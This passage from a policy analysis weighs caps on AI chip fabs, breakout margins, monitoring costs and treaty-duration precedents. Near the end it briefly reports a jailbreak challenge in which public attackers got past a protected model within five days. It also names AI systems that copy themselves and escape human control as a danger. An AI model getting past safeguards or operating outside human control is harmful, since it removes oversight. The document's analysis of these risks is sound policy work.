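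The second condition, the participation bound, requires that monitoring cost neither country more than it gains by cooperating instead of racing. That gain is 1.5, and monitoring costs 27 for each finding a month, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.0556 findings a month. The two bounds meet when the window is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or about 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time drops below this after month 18.9. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost the countries more than they gain by cooperating.

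The date moves a great deal when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
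| The follower has the leader's computing power and relies on its own research | Never |

"Supportable" is a weak standard here, because it requires only that cheating bring no gain on average, even if it would probably succeed. At the start of the pause, the minimum level of monitoring has only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. By Gan's formula, keeping the chance of a successful breakout below 10% would require 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. In an agreement about superintelligence, many governments would surely want the stricter standard.

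Most of the inputs are assumptions. Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control, which determine the payoffs. The cost of monitoring, the growth of computing power and a fixed 12-month window for answering a breakout by the leader are also assumptions. The follower's lag and catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The model also treats being overtaken as decisive in itself, although in Gan's simulation a leader that waits out a 36-month pause is overtaken and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, in month 39.6.

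The risks in the payoffs are also milder than those in the scenario that Gan borrows. With the scenario's own risks, a race at the start of the pause would be so dangerous that the leader would prefer to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after safety research has made a race less deadly. The 18.9-month figure therefore can't be used to predict how long a treaty would last. The finding that the window shrinks is much more robust, since it follows from growing computing power and a frozen gap.

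Growth in computing power is also where a cap on fabs could help. Gan gives a formula for two countries with equal capability and equal computing power:

response window = (1 ÷ g) × ln[1 + (e^(gL) − 1) × e^(−gd)]

Here d is the number of months since the pause began, and L is the lead that would make a breakout decisive, measured in months of full-speed progress from the start. The growth rate of research capacity, g, is half the growth rate of computing power, because Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research. With L at 12 months and the same critical window, different growth rates give these results:

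| Yearly growth of computing power | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| 16-fold (doubling every three months) | 8 |
| 4-fold (Gan's assumption) | 12 |
| 2.2-fold (Europe 2031's estimate for today) | 20 |
| 1.25-fold (Europe 2031's forecast for 2031) | 62 |

The last row assumes a pause much longer than the 36 months in Gan's example. Still, slower growth in the stock of chips could add years to an agreement that limits how countries use them, so a cap on fabs might be valuable even if it could not prevent a breakout by itself. But the formula assumes that algorithms do not improve during the pause. If they did, the window would close sooner.

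### Plan A and the choice to expand

Some people who want to slow AI down would still build far more computing power. The best-developed proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Under Plan A, the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips and send them to data centres that both can audit. They raise a shared ceiling on AI capability step by step, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Companies must publish their algorithms. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, describe a cap-and-trade system for computing power that holds growth to one doubling a year. Plan A therefore limits expansion only very loosely.

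According to a supplement to the plan, quoted in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the stock of computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by 26% to 100% a year from 2034 to 2040. Forethought estimates that this makes the stock 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040.

Forethought, a research group, compares the new computing power to dry tinder piling up in a city that has stopped a fire at its gates. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, after a hundredfold increase, the explosion would be about 25 times faster (5 × 5), so one that would otherwise have taken a year might take two weeks. If the deal broke down in 2040, after a 10,000-fold increase, the explosion would be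 about 600 times faster and might take less than a day.

These multiples are probably too high. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some steps take a fixed amount of time. More chips would not speed up an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. The figure for 2040 is also sensitive to the growth rate, and runs from about 240 to 1,600 times across the supplement's range for 2034 to 2040. With Gan's weaker link between computing power and research, the race would be ten times faster in 2033 and 100 times faster in 2040. Even a hundredfold increase would cut a year to less than four days, which is too little time for any government to organise sanctions.

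Forethought adds that as stocks grew, more companies and countries would be capable of such a race. A government that broke the agreement could also switch at once to published algorithms that had been banned under it. If each side feared the other might do this, both would be tempted to move first.

Gan's formula can also be used to test Plan A. The version for equal countries fits better, because Plan A makes algorithms public and lets China nearly catch up in computing power. Plan A's pause is to last 60 months. Under the formula, cooperation is supportable for almost exactly that long if computing power grows by 26% a year, but for only about 22 months if it doubles each year. These results depend on Gan's invented payoffs, but they suggest that the plan would need growth near the bottom of its own range or much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes.

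The plan accepts the risk for two reasons. First, as Forethought concedes, progress through larger models may be safer than progress through better algorithms, because developers with plenty of chips can use models that reason in readable text. With fewer chips, they might turn to more efficient models whose reasoning people cannot read. Second, algorithms are likely to leak to secret projects, whereas inspectors can count and guard chips.

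Large declared stocks also make a hidden stock matter less. In an online discussion of Plan A, the AI Futures Project argued that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under the plan, but might gain a lot in a world that had dismantled its chip industry.

Plan A also doubts that any agreement would last. Scott Alexander, who helped write parts of the scenario, expects in Astral Codex Ten that a deal that achieved nothing for 50 years would fall apart. Chips and algorithms would meanwhile improve until academic-grade hardware was enough to train a dangerous AI, and verification would then become impossible. On this view, the two governments have a decade or two to make AI safe, and they should use as much computing power as they can safely control. In case the deal breaks down, Plan A would put each side's data centres where the other could destroy them.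 Forethought doubts that a government would really do so.

Forethought leans towards the opposite order, in which governments first ban new fabs and growth in computing power and let AI advance slowly through software. If that proved unsafe, they could still allow more chips later. A government that had started with chips could reverse course only by destroying fabs and data centres that its economy had come to depend on. This is a strong argument for starting with a low cap.

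Progress through software has a serious drawback, because it reduces the number of chips needed for secret projects as well as declared ones. Forethought hopes that better security and algorithms that work only at large scale would limit leaks, but is not sure whether progress through software is safer than progress through more chips. The answer depends mostly on whether governments find it harder to keep algorithms secret or to control a huge stock of chips.

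### What a permanent cap can hold constant

A permanent cap would remove one cause of the shrinking margin, because companies would have no end date to prepare for. They might still build in the hope that a party would withdraw or the agreement would collapse, but at greater risk. If the cap covered tools as well as wafer starts, it could also hold the rate of production steady. The stock of chips would then level off once old chips wore out as fast as new ones were made.

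The agreement could not hold the dangerous quantity constant. If that quantity fell threefold each year, the parties would have to cut the cap threefold each year to keep breakout time at 24 months. A cap of 10,000 wafers a month would fall to about 3,300 after one year, 1,100 after two and 41 after five. No company would keep a leading-edge fab open for 41 wafers a month. Long before then, the chips already in data centres would matter more than any the fab could add.

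The strictest permanent limit would be to dismantle the chip industry. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion proposed destroying the fabs, the EUV machines and many existing chips, and guessed that rebuilding the supply chain and training leading AI systems again would take 10 to 20 years. The AI Futures Project replied that this plan might be as good as its own or better, but worried that a secret effort could keep improving its algorithms, and imagined a gain of 10 to 100 times between 2030 and 2040.

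That is only 1.26 to 1.58 times a year, much slower than the rate CNAS reported, as one might expect of a small group with few chips. Even so, a decade at the upper rate would reduce a dangerous quantity of ten million chips in 2030 to 100,000 by 2040, the size of the secret project itself. The participant answered that chips probably last only about five years. If so, a hidden stock from 2030 would be mostly worn out by 2040, and without working fabs its owners could not replace it.

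## Whether permanent limits can be negotiated when chips are in commercial demand

Under a permanent cap, chipmakers would have no expiry date to build up capacity for, but governments would have to give up chips that customers want to buy for as long as the agreement lasted. Iran insisted on a right to commercial enrichment even though it had only one power reactor to supply. The commercial reason to resist a permanent limit is stronger for chips, because chipmakers in late 2026 can't produce enough to meet demand.

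### What a cap would forgo

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an industry body, expects chip sales of about $1.8 trillion in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total, and $2.6 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027*, 2026). *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (Chen, 2026) puts sales in the third quarter of 2026 at $517.7 billion.

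Much of the increase comes from higher prices. In August, the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast a somewhat lower total of $1.56 trillion for the year. Memory revenue would rise almost fourfold, from $220 billion to $837 billion, and account for more than four fifths of the industry's growth. No memory maker can expand its factories that fast. Revenue from all other chips would rise by 22%, which is probably a better guide to how fast chip production is growing.

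Gartner estimates that AI data centres account for 36.5% of chip revenue in 2026, or about $570 billion, and expects their share to pass 53% by 2030. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's third-quarter revenue and smartphones 21%, according to the Chinese report *TSMC's Third-Quarter Net Profit Hits Record High* (JRJ, 2026).

AI chips also take up a growing share of the most advanced wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre logic in 2025. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI uses just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will use 86% in 2027. The two estimates cover different processes, so they can't be compared directly. But most major AI chips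 are moving to the 3-nanometre process, so a cap on those wafers would increasingly limit AI. It would harm phone makers less, and AI companies more, than it would have in 2025.

Most of the money is made after the wafer leaves the fab. The four designers spent about $53 billion on chip components in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, but only $7 billion of that on logic wafers. Nvidia alone reported revenue of $115.8 billion for a single quarter in November 2026, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

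Chipmakers are building for this demand. The industry association SEMI expects spending on equipment for fabs that use standard 300-millimetre wafers to rise from $149 billion in 2026 to $227 billion in 2029, according to Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026). A Korean report on the same forecast, Park Ji-eun's *AI Boom Lifts Chip Equipment Investment* (2026), also gives a figure of $47.5 billion for construction in 2026. Companies will start building 20 fabs or production lines that year and 18 more in 2027. Zhang reports that TSMC has nearly 25 projects under way, and that analysts expect it to invest about $75 billion in 2027, compared with $60–64 billion in 2026. Many companies would therefore have half-finished fabs if a cap were signed in the next few years, and they would want to know who would pay for them.

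The sales that a cap would prevent give a rough estimate of its yearly cost. In the earlier example, the highest safe cap for a dangerous quantity of ten million H100-equivalents was 25,000 wafers a month, or 15 million chips a year. Assuming growth of 2.5-fold a year, world output in 2026 is about 32 million H100-equivalents. A single worldwide cap at that level would remove slightly more than half of this output, or about $300 billion of the $570 billion in sales. The cap for a dangerous quantity of one million H100-equivalents would remove about 95%, or $540 billion.

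Lost sales are a poor measure of the economic loss from a cap on chip production. They overstate it because the engineers, electricity and capital that now go into AI chips would produce something else, but they also leave out what many users gain from AI beyond the price they pay. Scarcity would also raise prices, so the companies that held production quotas might lose very little. Memory makers have just had a record year because they could not meet demand. Buyers would bear most of the loss from a cap, and governments would probably hear from them as often as from the chipmakers.

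### How the cost grows with the length of the cap

Suppose a cap causes a loss of V in its first year, and the loss then grows at a rate g. Economists discount later losses, here at a rate r of 5% a year. The present cost of a cap that lasts T years is:

cost = V ÷ (r − g) × [1 − ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + r))^T]

If g equals r, the formula becomes T × V ÷ (1 + r). At a discount rate of 5%, it gives these totals:

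| Yearly growth of the loss | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7V | 12.5V | 18.3V | 20V |
| 3% | 8.7V | 16.0V | 30.9V | 50V |
| 5% | 9.5V | 19.0V | 47.6V | No upper bound |
| 10% | 11.8V | 30.7V | 185V | No upper bound |

If the annual loss stays constant, a permanent cap costs 2.6 times as much as a ten-year cap but only about a tenth more than a 50-year one, so a government that could accept 50 years would have little reason to refuse a permanent cap. If the loss grows by 3% a year, a permanent cap costs nearly six times as much as a ten-year one. If it grows by 5% or more, each year adds at least as much to the total as the year before, and the total cost of a permanent cap grows without limit.

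No loss can grow faster than the economy forever. If chip sales kept rising at the 44% that WSTS forecasts for 2027, they would exceed today's total world output within about 11 years. So the missing upper bound mainly shows that the cost of a permanent limit depends on a guess about the distant future. Governments are likely to estimate a high cost. Finke assumes that the parties to an AI agreement would expect unrestricted AI to bring a large and lasting increase in economic growth. A government that believed this would expect the forgone income to compound for decades.

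The benefit of a cap is the risk it removes. In any given year, the cap is worth keeping if

probability of catastrophe that the cap removes × cost of the catastrophe > that year's loss

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. At the same discount rate, a catastrophe that permanently ended it would cost 20 times that, or $2,400 trillion, even counting only lost income. A cap that costs $300 billion a year would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the yearly risk of such a catastrophe by one in 8,000. The stricter cap, at $540 billion a year, would have to lower it by about one in 4,400.

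Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. If a cap on fabs removed only a tenth of that risk over 20 years, it would lower the risk by one percentage point, or one in 2,000 per year, and easily justify its cost. For someone who put the total risk at 0.1%, the same cap would cost many times what it was worth. Whether the cap is worth its cost depends much more on the estimate of extinction risk than on the discount rate or the sales figures.

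The same test applies to permanence, since a permanent cap also removes risk forever and the total risk removed may have no upper bound either. The result depends on whether the cap keeps removing enough risk in later years. The case that it would is weak, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a breakout needs. A cap fixed at 25,000 wafers a month would remove less risk with each passing year, while probably forgoing more income. Even if AI remained just as dangerous, the cap could be worth the lost income in its first few years but not in its thirtieth.

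### Why states prefer finite terms

In *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos uses a model to explain why states agree to finite terms. The states in her model expect an agreement to benefit them but do not know how large each one's share will be. If they sign a permanent agreement and conditions turn against one of them, that state must accept a poor share or break the agreement. A cautious government may prefer not to sign. A finite term limits how much it can lose, because the parties can see how the agreement works in practice and then renegotiate.

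In the model, states plan to renegotiate only when they are uncertain enough to justify the effort. They also choose a longer first term when results fluctuate from year to year, because they need more time to tell a lasting change from a passing one. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos tested the argument on a random sample of treaties and found that greater uncertainty made finite terms more likely.

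By this standard, the chip industry is a bad candidate for a permanent agreement. In December 2025, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) forecast 2026 sales of $975 billion. By spring the forecast had risen to $1.51 trillion (EconoTimes, *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion*, 2026), and with a month of the year left it was 85% above the original forecast. The forecast for 2027 rose from $1.9 trillion in spring (WSTS, 2026) to $2.6 trillion about half a year later.

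It was just as hard to foresee how the gains would be divided. According to Gartner, memory's share of chip revenue doubled from 27% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. If governments had divided a permanent quota in 2025 by each country's chip revenue, countries that make memory, above all South Korea, would have wanted to renegotiate it within a year.

The model's point about fluctuations is also a reason to avoid a very short term. Memory prices have repeatedly boomed and collapsed, and governments that renegotiated after two years might divide the quota based on prices at a peak. Finke recommends a five-year agreement with a possible two-year extension. Five years may be long enough to outlast one price cycle, but it also gives a chipmaker time to have a new fab ready on the day the agreement ends.

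Koremenos's explanation fits the evidence on why states choose finite terms, but it assumes that the parties can renegotiate from roughly the position they were in when they signed. A cap on fabs does not preserve that position if companies spend the term preparing for the cap to expire. The finite term that persuades a cautious state to sign would then also reduce the safety that other states hoped to gain from its signature.

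### What states have limited permanently

Governments have restricted chipmaking before, but only for a fixed number of years and never by capping a country's total output. The permanent limits they have agreed on cover weapons, or products that industry learned to replace.

| Measure | What it restricts | Original term | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Japan semiconductor agreement (1986) | Low-priced Japanese chip exports | 5 years | A second agreement, from 1991 to 1996 |
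| US CHIPS Act (2022) | Expansion of subsidised firms' fabs in China and some other countries | 10 years from each award | The first restrictions end in 2034 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | Nuclear weapons | 25 years | Indefinite extension in 1995 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | No end date | Almost complete phase-out of CFCs by 2010 |

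The CHIPS Act comes closest to a capacity cap. Chipmakers that accept its subsidies to build in the United States may not materially expand their chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. In 2023 the Department of Commerce set the threshold for a material expansion at a 5% increase in an advanced fab's capacity, with looser rules for older kinds of chip. A company that breaks the terms may have to repay the whole subsidy. TSMC, which runs a fab in Nanjing, accepted these terms in November 2024 along with an award of up to $6.6 billion.

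That limit was acceptable because the government paid for it and the companies remained free to expand everywhere else. A worldwide cap on AI chips would remove that freedom, so the payment would have to be much larger. The ten-year term is also short for an agreement on superintelligence, though it is long for an industry that replaces its leading process every two or three years.

The 1986 agreement was about prices. American chipmakers accused Japanese rivals of selling memory below cost, and Japan agreed to stop this and to open its market to foreign chips. To keep prices up, Japan's trade ministry pressed its companies to make less memory. By 1988 prices had risen sharply, which hurt American computer makers and brought Japanese memory makers large profits. Samsung, a South Korean company outside the agreement, expanded and had become the largest maker of this type of memory by the early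 1990s.

An outsider would find it harder to do the same with AI chips today, because it would need lithography machines that only ASML makes. But the profits from scarcity would be far larger than in 1988 and would last as long as the cap did, so under a permanent cap every country outside it would always have a reason to develop its own machines.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

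The Non-Proliferation Treaty is Koremenos's main example. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed unlimited duration in their August 1967 draft. West Germany and Italy, among others, objected to a permanent commitment whose effects they could not predict. They worried that inspections and restrictions would handicap their civil nuclear industries but not those of the nuclear powers. The compromise was a term of 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty for another fixed period or indefinitely.

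In May 1995, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without a vote. By then they had 25 years of evidence on its effects. Germany and Japan had built large nuclear power industries under inspection, and few of the original fears had come true. In return for the extension, governments without nuclear weapons got concessions including a list of disarmament goals and a resolution on the Middle East. Article X still lets members leave on three months' notice (Finke mistakenly gives six), but only North Korea has tried.

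This is an encouraging precedent for making a temporary chip agreement permanent, but the treaty never limited the commercial activity that West Germany and Italy wanted to protect. Its members made the ban on weapons and the inspection of civil plants permanent, and left enrichment capacity uncapped. A chip agreement on the same model would permanently ban dangerous AI and monitor fabs, but would not limit the number of fabs.

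Finke's survey of treaties supports the distinction. The Biological Weapons Convention has unlimited duration and 189 parties, and none has withdrawn. It bans weapons but allows medical work and research. The Paris Agreement on climate change also has no end date, but it affects how countries use fuel, and the United States has left it twice. Evidently, unlimited duration does not stop a government from leaving a treaty when the costs fall on its own industry.

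### Substitutes and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that countries can agree to permanent limits on a product in commercial demand, because it ended the profitable trade in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs were in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam around the world when scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer. No party has withdrawn from the protocol.

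The parties to the Montreal Protocol reached a permanent ban on CFC production in stages. The 1987 text required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and chemical companies were by then developing replacements. In 1990 the parties agreed on a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund that has paid out billions of dollars helped them switch. The parties exempted a few uses with no ready substitute, such as asthma inhalers.

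Under these conditions, the yearly loss V in the formula shrank. Giving up CFCs at first meant giving up cheap refrigeration, but a decade later it meant buying a different coolant. For AI chips, the loss is more likely to grow, because buyers want computing power itself, and a substitute that supplied as much computing power would be just as useful in a breakout.

A chip that could run existing AI models but not train new ones would come closer to a real substitute. Scher and colleagues want their coalition to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips that distinguish running models from training them, which would allow wider use of AI chips with fewer inspections. If these mechanisms worked reliably, governments might permanently end production of ordinary AI chips and allow unlimited production of the restricted kind. Nobody has shown that the mechanisms would resist tampering by a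 government that owned the chips and had years to study them. Running existing models may also become dangerous, because AI systems already do a growing share of AI research.

### The dispute over open-ended limits

People who favour long limits disagree about whether the limits should ever end. Finke cites the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who argues in *Keep the Future Human* that some levels of AI capability should never be built, which would require a permanent limit. Scher and colleagues propose an open-ended limit that would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. They think a pause of about five years might greatly reduce the risk but might also be too short, because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe. A longer agreement could end early if the problem turned out to be easy, whereas governments might fail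 to extend a short one in time.

They acknowledge that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI, give up the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors and hurt industry and financial markets. They accept this because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. Yet they want to restrict training and research for decades while letting monitored chip production continue, with room for modest growth, even though they expect catastrophe without an agreement.

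Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. They argue that AI is a general industrial capability, like a country's energy supply or engineering workforce, and that treating it as a class of weapons suited to "count-and-cap" verification is a mistake. The same model can draft a legal document in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. They also expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts held American companies to it. (The passage on counting and capping comes from a section that they say the AI model Claude largely wrote, from ideas they developed with it.)

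The legal document example is a good argument against inspecting models, but it has little bearing on fabs, because an inspector can count wafers without knowing what the finished chips will do. Dodge and Hochberg themselves recommend strict export controls on lithography tools, advanced packaging and chips, which they regard as real chokepoints. If a government can find and withhold these goods, inspectors should be able to count them too. Export controls do not depend on a rival's honesty, while a monitored cap on declared fabs does to some extent, though less than a promise about software would.

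Their description of AI as a general industrial capability is a stronger argument against a permanent cap. Demand for such a capability has no natural end, so the cost of a cap would keep growing with the economy. They also cite estimates that the chokepoints will lose half their strength within five to ten years. If that is right, a permanent cap would become harder to enforce within the term of an ordinary temporary one. Inspectors could still count wafers in declared fabs, but other governments would find it harder to rule out undeclared fabs.

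Finke's analysis helps explain why the two camps focus on different questions. Governments that strongly believe in a danger care less about sovereignty and precedent. Finke notes that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted unprecedented international inspections because they feared nuclear war. Governments that mainly expect economic gains care more about whether a restriction ends when the danger does. Finke rates an agreement with no condition for relaxing it as poor on sovereignty and only moderately accurate at matching restrictions to the real risk. A permanent cap would therefore require several powerful governments to become and remain much more afraid of AI than they are now.

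Finke also imagines restrictions that would never need to be relaxed, because they would directly target what makes AI dangerous. One example is a ban on systems that can copy themselves and operate without human control. Wafers are a rough proxy for that danger, and the relation between the two changes every year. A permanent ban on the danger itself makes more sense than a permanent limit on wafers, but nobody yet knows how to define a dangerous capability precisely enough that developers cannot get around the definition.

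### Permanent monitoring with an adjustable volume

A compromise would make monitoring of chip production permanent but let the permitted volume change, so parties would not permanently give up the right to produce more. MIRI's draft and Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal for national quotas both work roughly this way. MIRI's draft also lets the parties change its limits on training after the agreement takes effect.

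Governments already control some legal drugs in this way. Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, which has no end date, each country estimates every year how much morphine and similar drugs its patients and researchers will need, and must keep manufacture and imports within that amount. An international board checks the estimates. The American drug quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues take as a model help the United States comply with the convention. The arrangement has lasted more than 60 years, through large changes in medicine, because the convention never fixed the volume permanently.

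Hospitals need a limited amount of morphine, however, and no one can say how many AI chips the world needs. A chip quota based on demand would rise with the market and soon remove the breakout margin, so the parties would have to calculate the quota from the breakout time they wanted to preserve.

Such a quota would often have to fall. If the parties lowered their estimate of the dangerous quantity from ten million H100-equivalents to five million, the cap in the earlier example would drop from 25,000 wafers a month to 12,500. Governments that had signed in the hope of growth would be asked to close production lines, and their companies might refuse to invest in fabs that an international council could idle at short notice.

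Governments could afford to compensate the companies that run the fabs, but could hardly afford to compensate the chip designers, memory makers and AI companies that depend on them. At $18,000 a wafer, 12,500 wafers a month are worth $2.7 billion a year, less than half of what the United States awarded TSMC under the CHIPS Act. Those wafers would have yielded 7.5 million chips a year. Gartner's total implies about $17,500 of data-centre chip revenue for each H100-equivalent, so the lost chip sales would be about $130 billion a year.

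Permanent monitoring seems much easier to negotiate than a permanent limit on production volume. Inspections of civil nuclear plants already have no end date, and monitoring a fab costs far less than closing it. Chipmakers would still object, because a leading-edge process is among the most valuable trade secrets in any industry, and a rival government would be among those entitled to assurance. Other governments could see from the monitoring how fast their margin was shrinking, but they would still have to agree on a lower quota before the margin was gone.

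## Treaty terms that can replace or soften a fixed end date

Under a plain sunset clause, the cap ends if governments cannot agree on a new limit in time. Negotiators could choose a different default for when there is no new agreement, replace the end date with a test, or limit what a party may do once the cap is gone. Arms control offers precedents for many of these terms, but nobody has tried any of them on chip production.

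### A fixed term with a renewal vote

The mildest change is to let the parties extend the cap shortly before it expires. For example, START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, had a 15-year term that the parties could extend by five years at a time. They let it expire in December 2009 while still negotiating its successor, New START, which took effect in February 2011. For the 14 months in between, neither side had a treaty right to inspect the other's nuclear forces.

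That gap did little harm, because missiles take years to build and neither government wanted many more of them. Chips can be made faster. Fab lines that start 10,000 wafers a month could finish about five million H100-equivalents in 14 months, even if they began empty.

New START had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it in February 2021, days before it would have expired, and used all five years at once. Two years later, Russia suspended its participation, alleging, as Finke notes, that the United States was not complying. When the treaty expired in February 2026, its text allowed no further extension and the governments had no successor ready.

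A cap that needs renewal votes stays in force only as long as every vote succeeds. If one fails, the breakout margin shrinks just as it would under a sunset clause. A cap with five-year terms needs three renewals to last 20 years. If each renewal has an 80% chance of passing, the cap has only a 51% chance of lasting that long.

A last-minute vote like the one in 2021 would be especially bad for a cap on fabs. A chipmaker needs about three years to build a new fab, so it would have to start long before it knew the result. The parties could instead vote three years before the end date and ban new construction until then. But with a five-year term, that vote would come in the second year, before anyone had learned much about how the cap was working.

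### A minimum term followed by notice

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, continued by default. Under Article XXIII, it would last until 31 December 1936 or until two years after a party gave notice to end it, whichever was later. Keeping the limits therefore required no vote, but one party's notice would end them for all five powers.

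Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. (Finke's appendix puts this at the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty was less than 13 years old.) The limits stayed in force for two more years, which the parties used to prepare. Britain ordered two battleships in July 1936, and its shipyards began building them on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaty ended. Japan designed the *Yamato* at nearly twice the treaty's maximum size and began building it in November 1937. The ship entered service in December 1941, seven years after the notice.

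A new fab might also take seven years, with two of notice, three of construction and two to reach full production. But the other naval powers had that much time only because the treaty barred Japan from starting on the *Yamato* during the notice period. Japan did prepare to add aircraft carriers faster by building auxiliary ships that it could later convert, much as a chipmaker might fill a new building with tools for phone chips.

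A notice period can be useless if a country keeps expanding its chipmaking capacity during it. The country in the earlier example is allowed to start 1,000 wafers a month and needs one million H100-equivalents. Suppose it also has a finished building and enough tools in storage for another 9,000 wafers a month, which would take a year to install. The table shows its breakout time on the day the notice period ends.

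| Notice period | If it may install tools during the notice | If it may not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 17 months |
| 4 months | 13 months | 17 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 17 months |
| 24 months | 6 months | 17 months |

In the middle column, a longer notice period leaves less breakout time. If other governments need nine months to respond and begin only when the notice runs out, a 12-month notice leaves them with a breakout margin of −3 months, or eight months if the treaty bars installation. Those governments could respond as soon as they received the notice, but sanctions would be hard to justify against a government that was still obeying every rule.

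Finke recommends a notice period of four months, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. In a survey Finke cites of 86 international agreements, only about 28% have a shorter notice period. Finke wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of an outside country that is about to catch up, and would not include a withdrawal clause if no outside country could. For a cap on fabs, the danger is more likely to come from the member that leaves, and four months would then be too short for a nine-month response.

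Scher and colleagues' draft treaty for MIRI goes much further than freezing expansion. It has unlimited duration, but a party may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months, the party must either move its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment out of its territory, to a place the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. If it complied, its breakout time would grow during the notice period, perhaps to many years.

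A government that leaves in order to build superintelligence has little reason to give up its fabs first. A government that only wants to make more phone chips would lose the machines it needs, since the rule covers advanced chipmaking equipment in general. Either government might prefer to break the treaty without giving notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawal is hard to prevent, noting that North Korea kept building nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. Their draft therefore lets the remaining parties use force against a former member if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

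### Conditions in place of a date

A relaxation condition raises the limit when the parties have met an agreed test, however long that takes. Finke judges possible tests by how accurately they track the real danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave governments, and whether they have worked in earlier treaties. For governments that are seriously worried about AI, Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ratings are Finke's own judgments:

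| What ends or loosens the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
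| Conditions that the parties choose later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness rates highly on accuracy. It covers safety research as well as society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. But nobody knows how to measure it well. Finke considers a council of experts who would estimate the risk of catastrophe, but governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter or how cautious to be.

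A technical test would leave less room for argument. For example, the parties could require an AI system that produces no harmful output however hard people try to provoke it. Finke describes an experiment in which testers attacked a protected model for about 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the parties to a treaty had relied on the first result, they would have relaxed its limits too early.

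Some of the tests are also easy to manipulate. If the cap ended after a period without AI incidents, anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident. If it ended when certain countries had joined a global AI project, any one of them could delay the end for the others by staying out. Companies with unused fabs would have a strong motive to satisfy the letter of whatever test the parties chose.

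Relaxation conditions still help preserve the breakout margin, because without a known end date, a company that builds a fab early may have to leave it empty for many years. An accurate condition would also make the margin less important, because a government that broke out could build AI that people knew how to control, though it might neglect the safety methods in its hurry.

Finke envisions a series of increases. For a cap on fabs, the hardest test should come before the first increase, because small early increases reduce breakout time the most.

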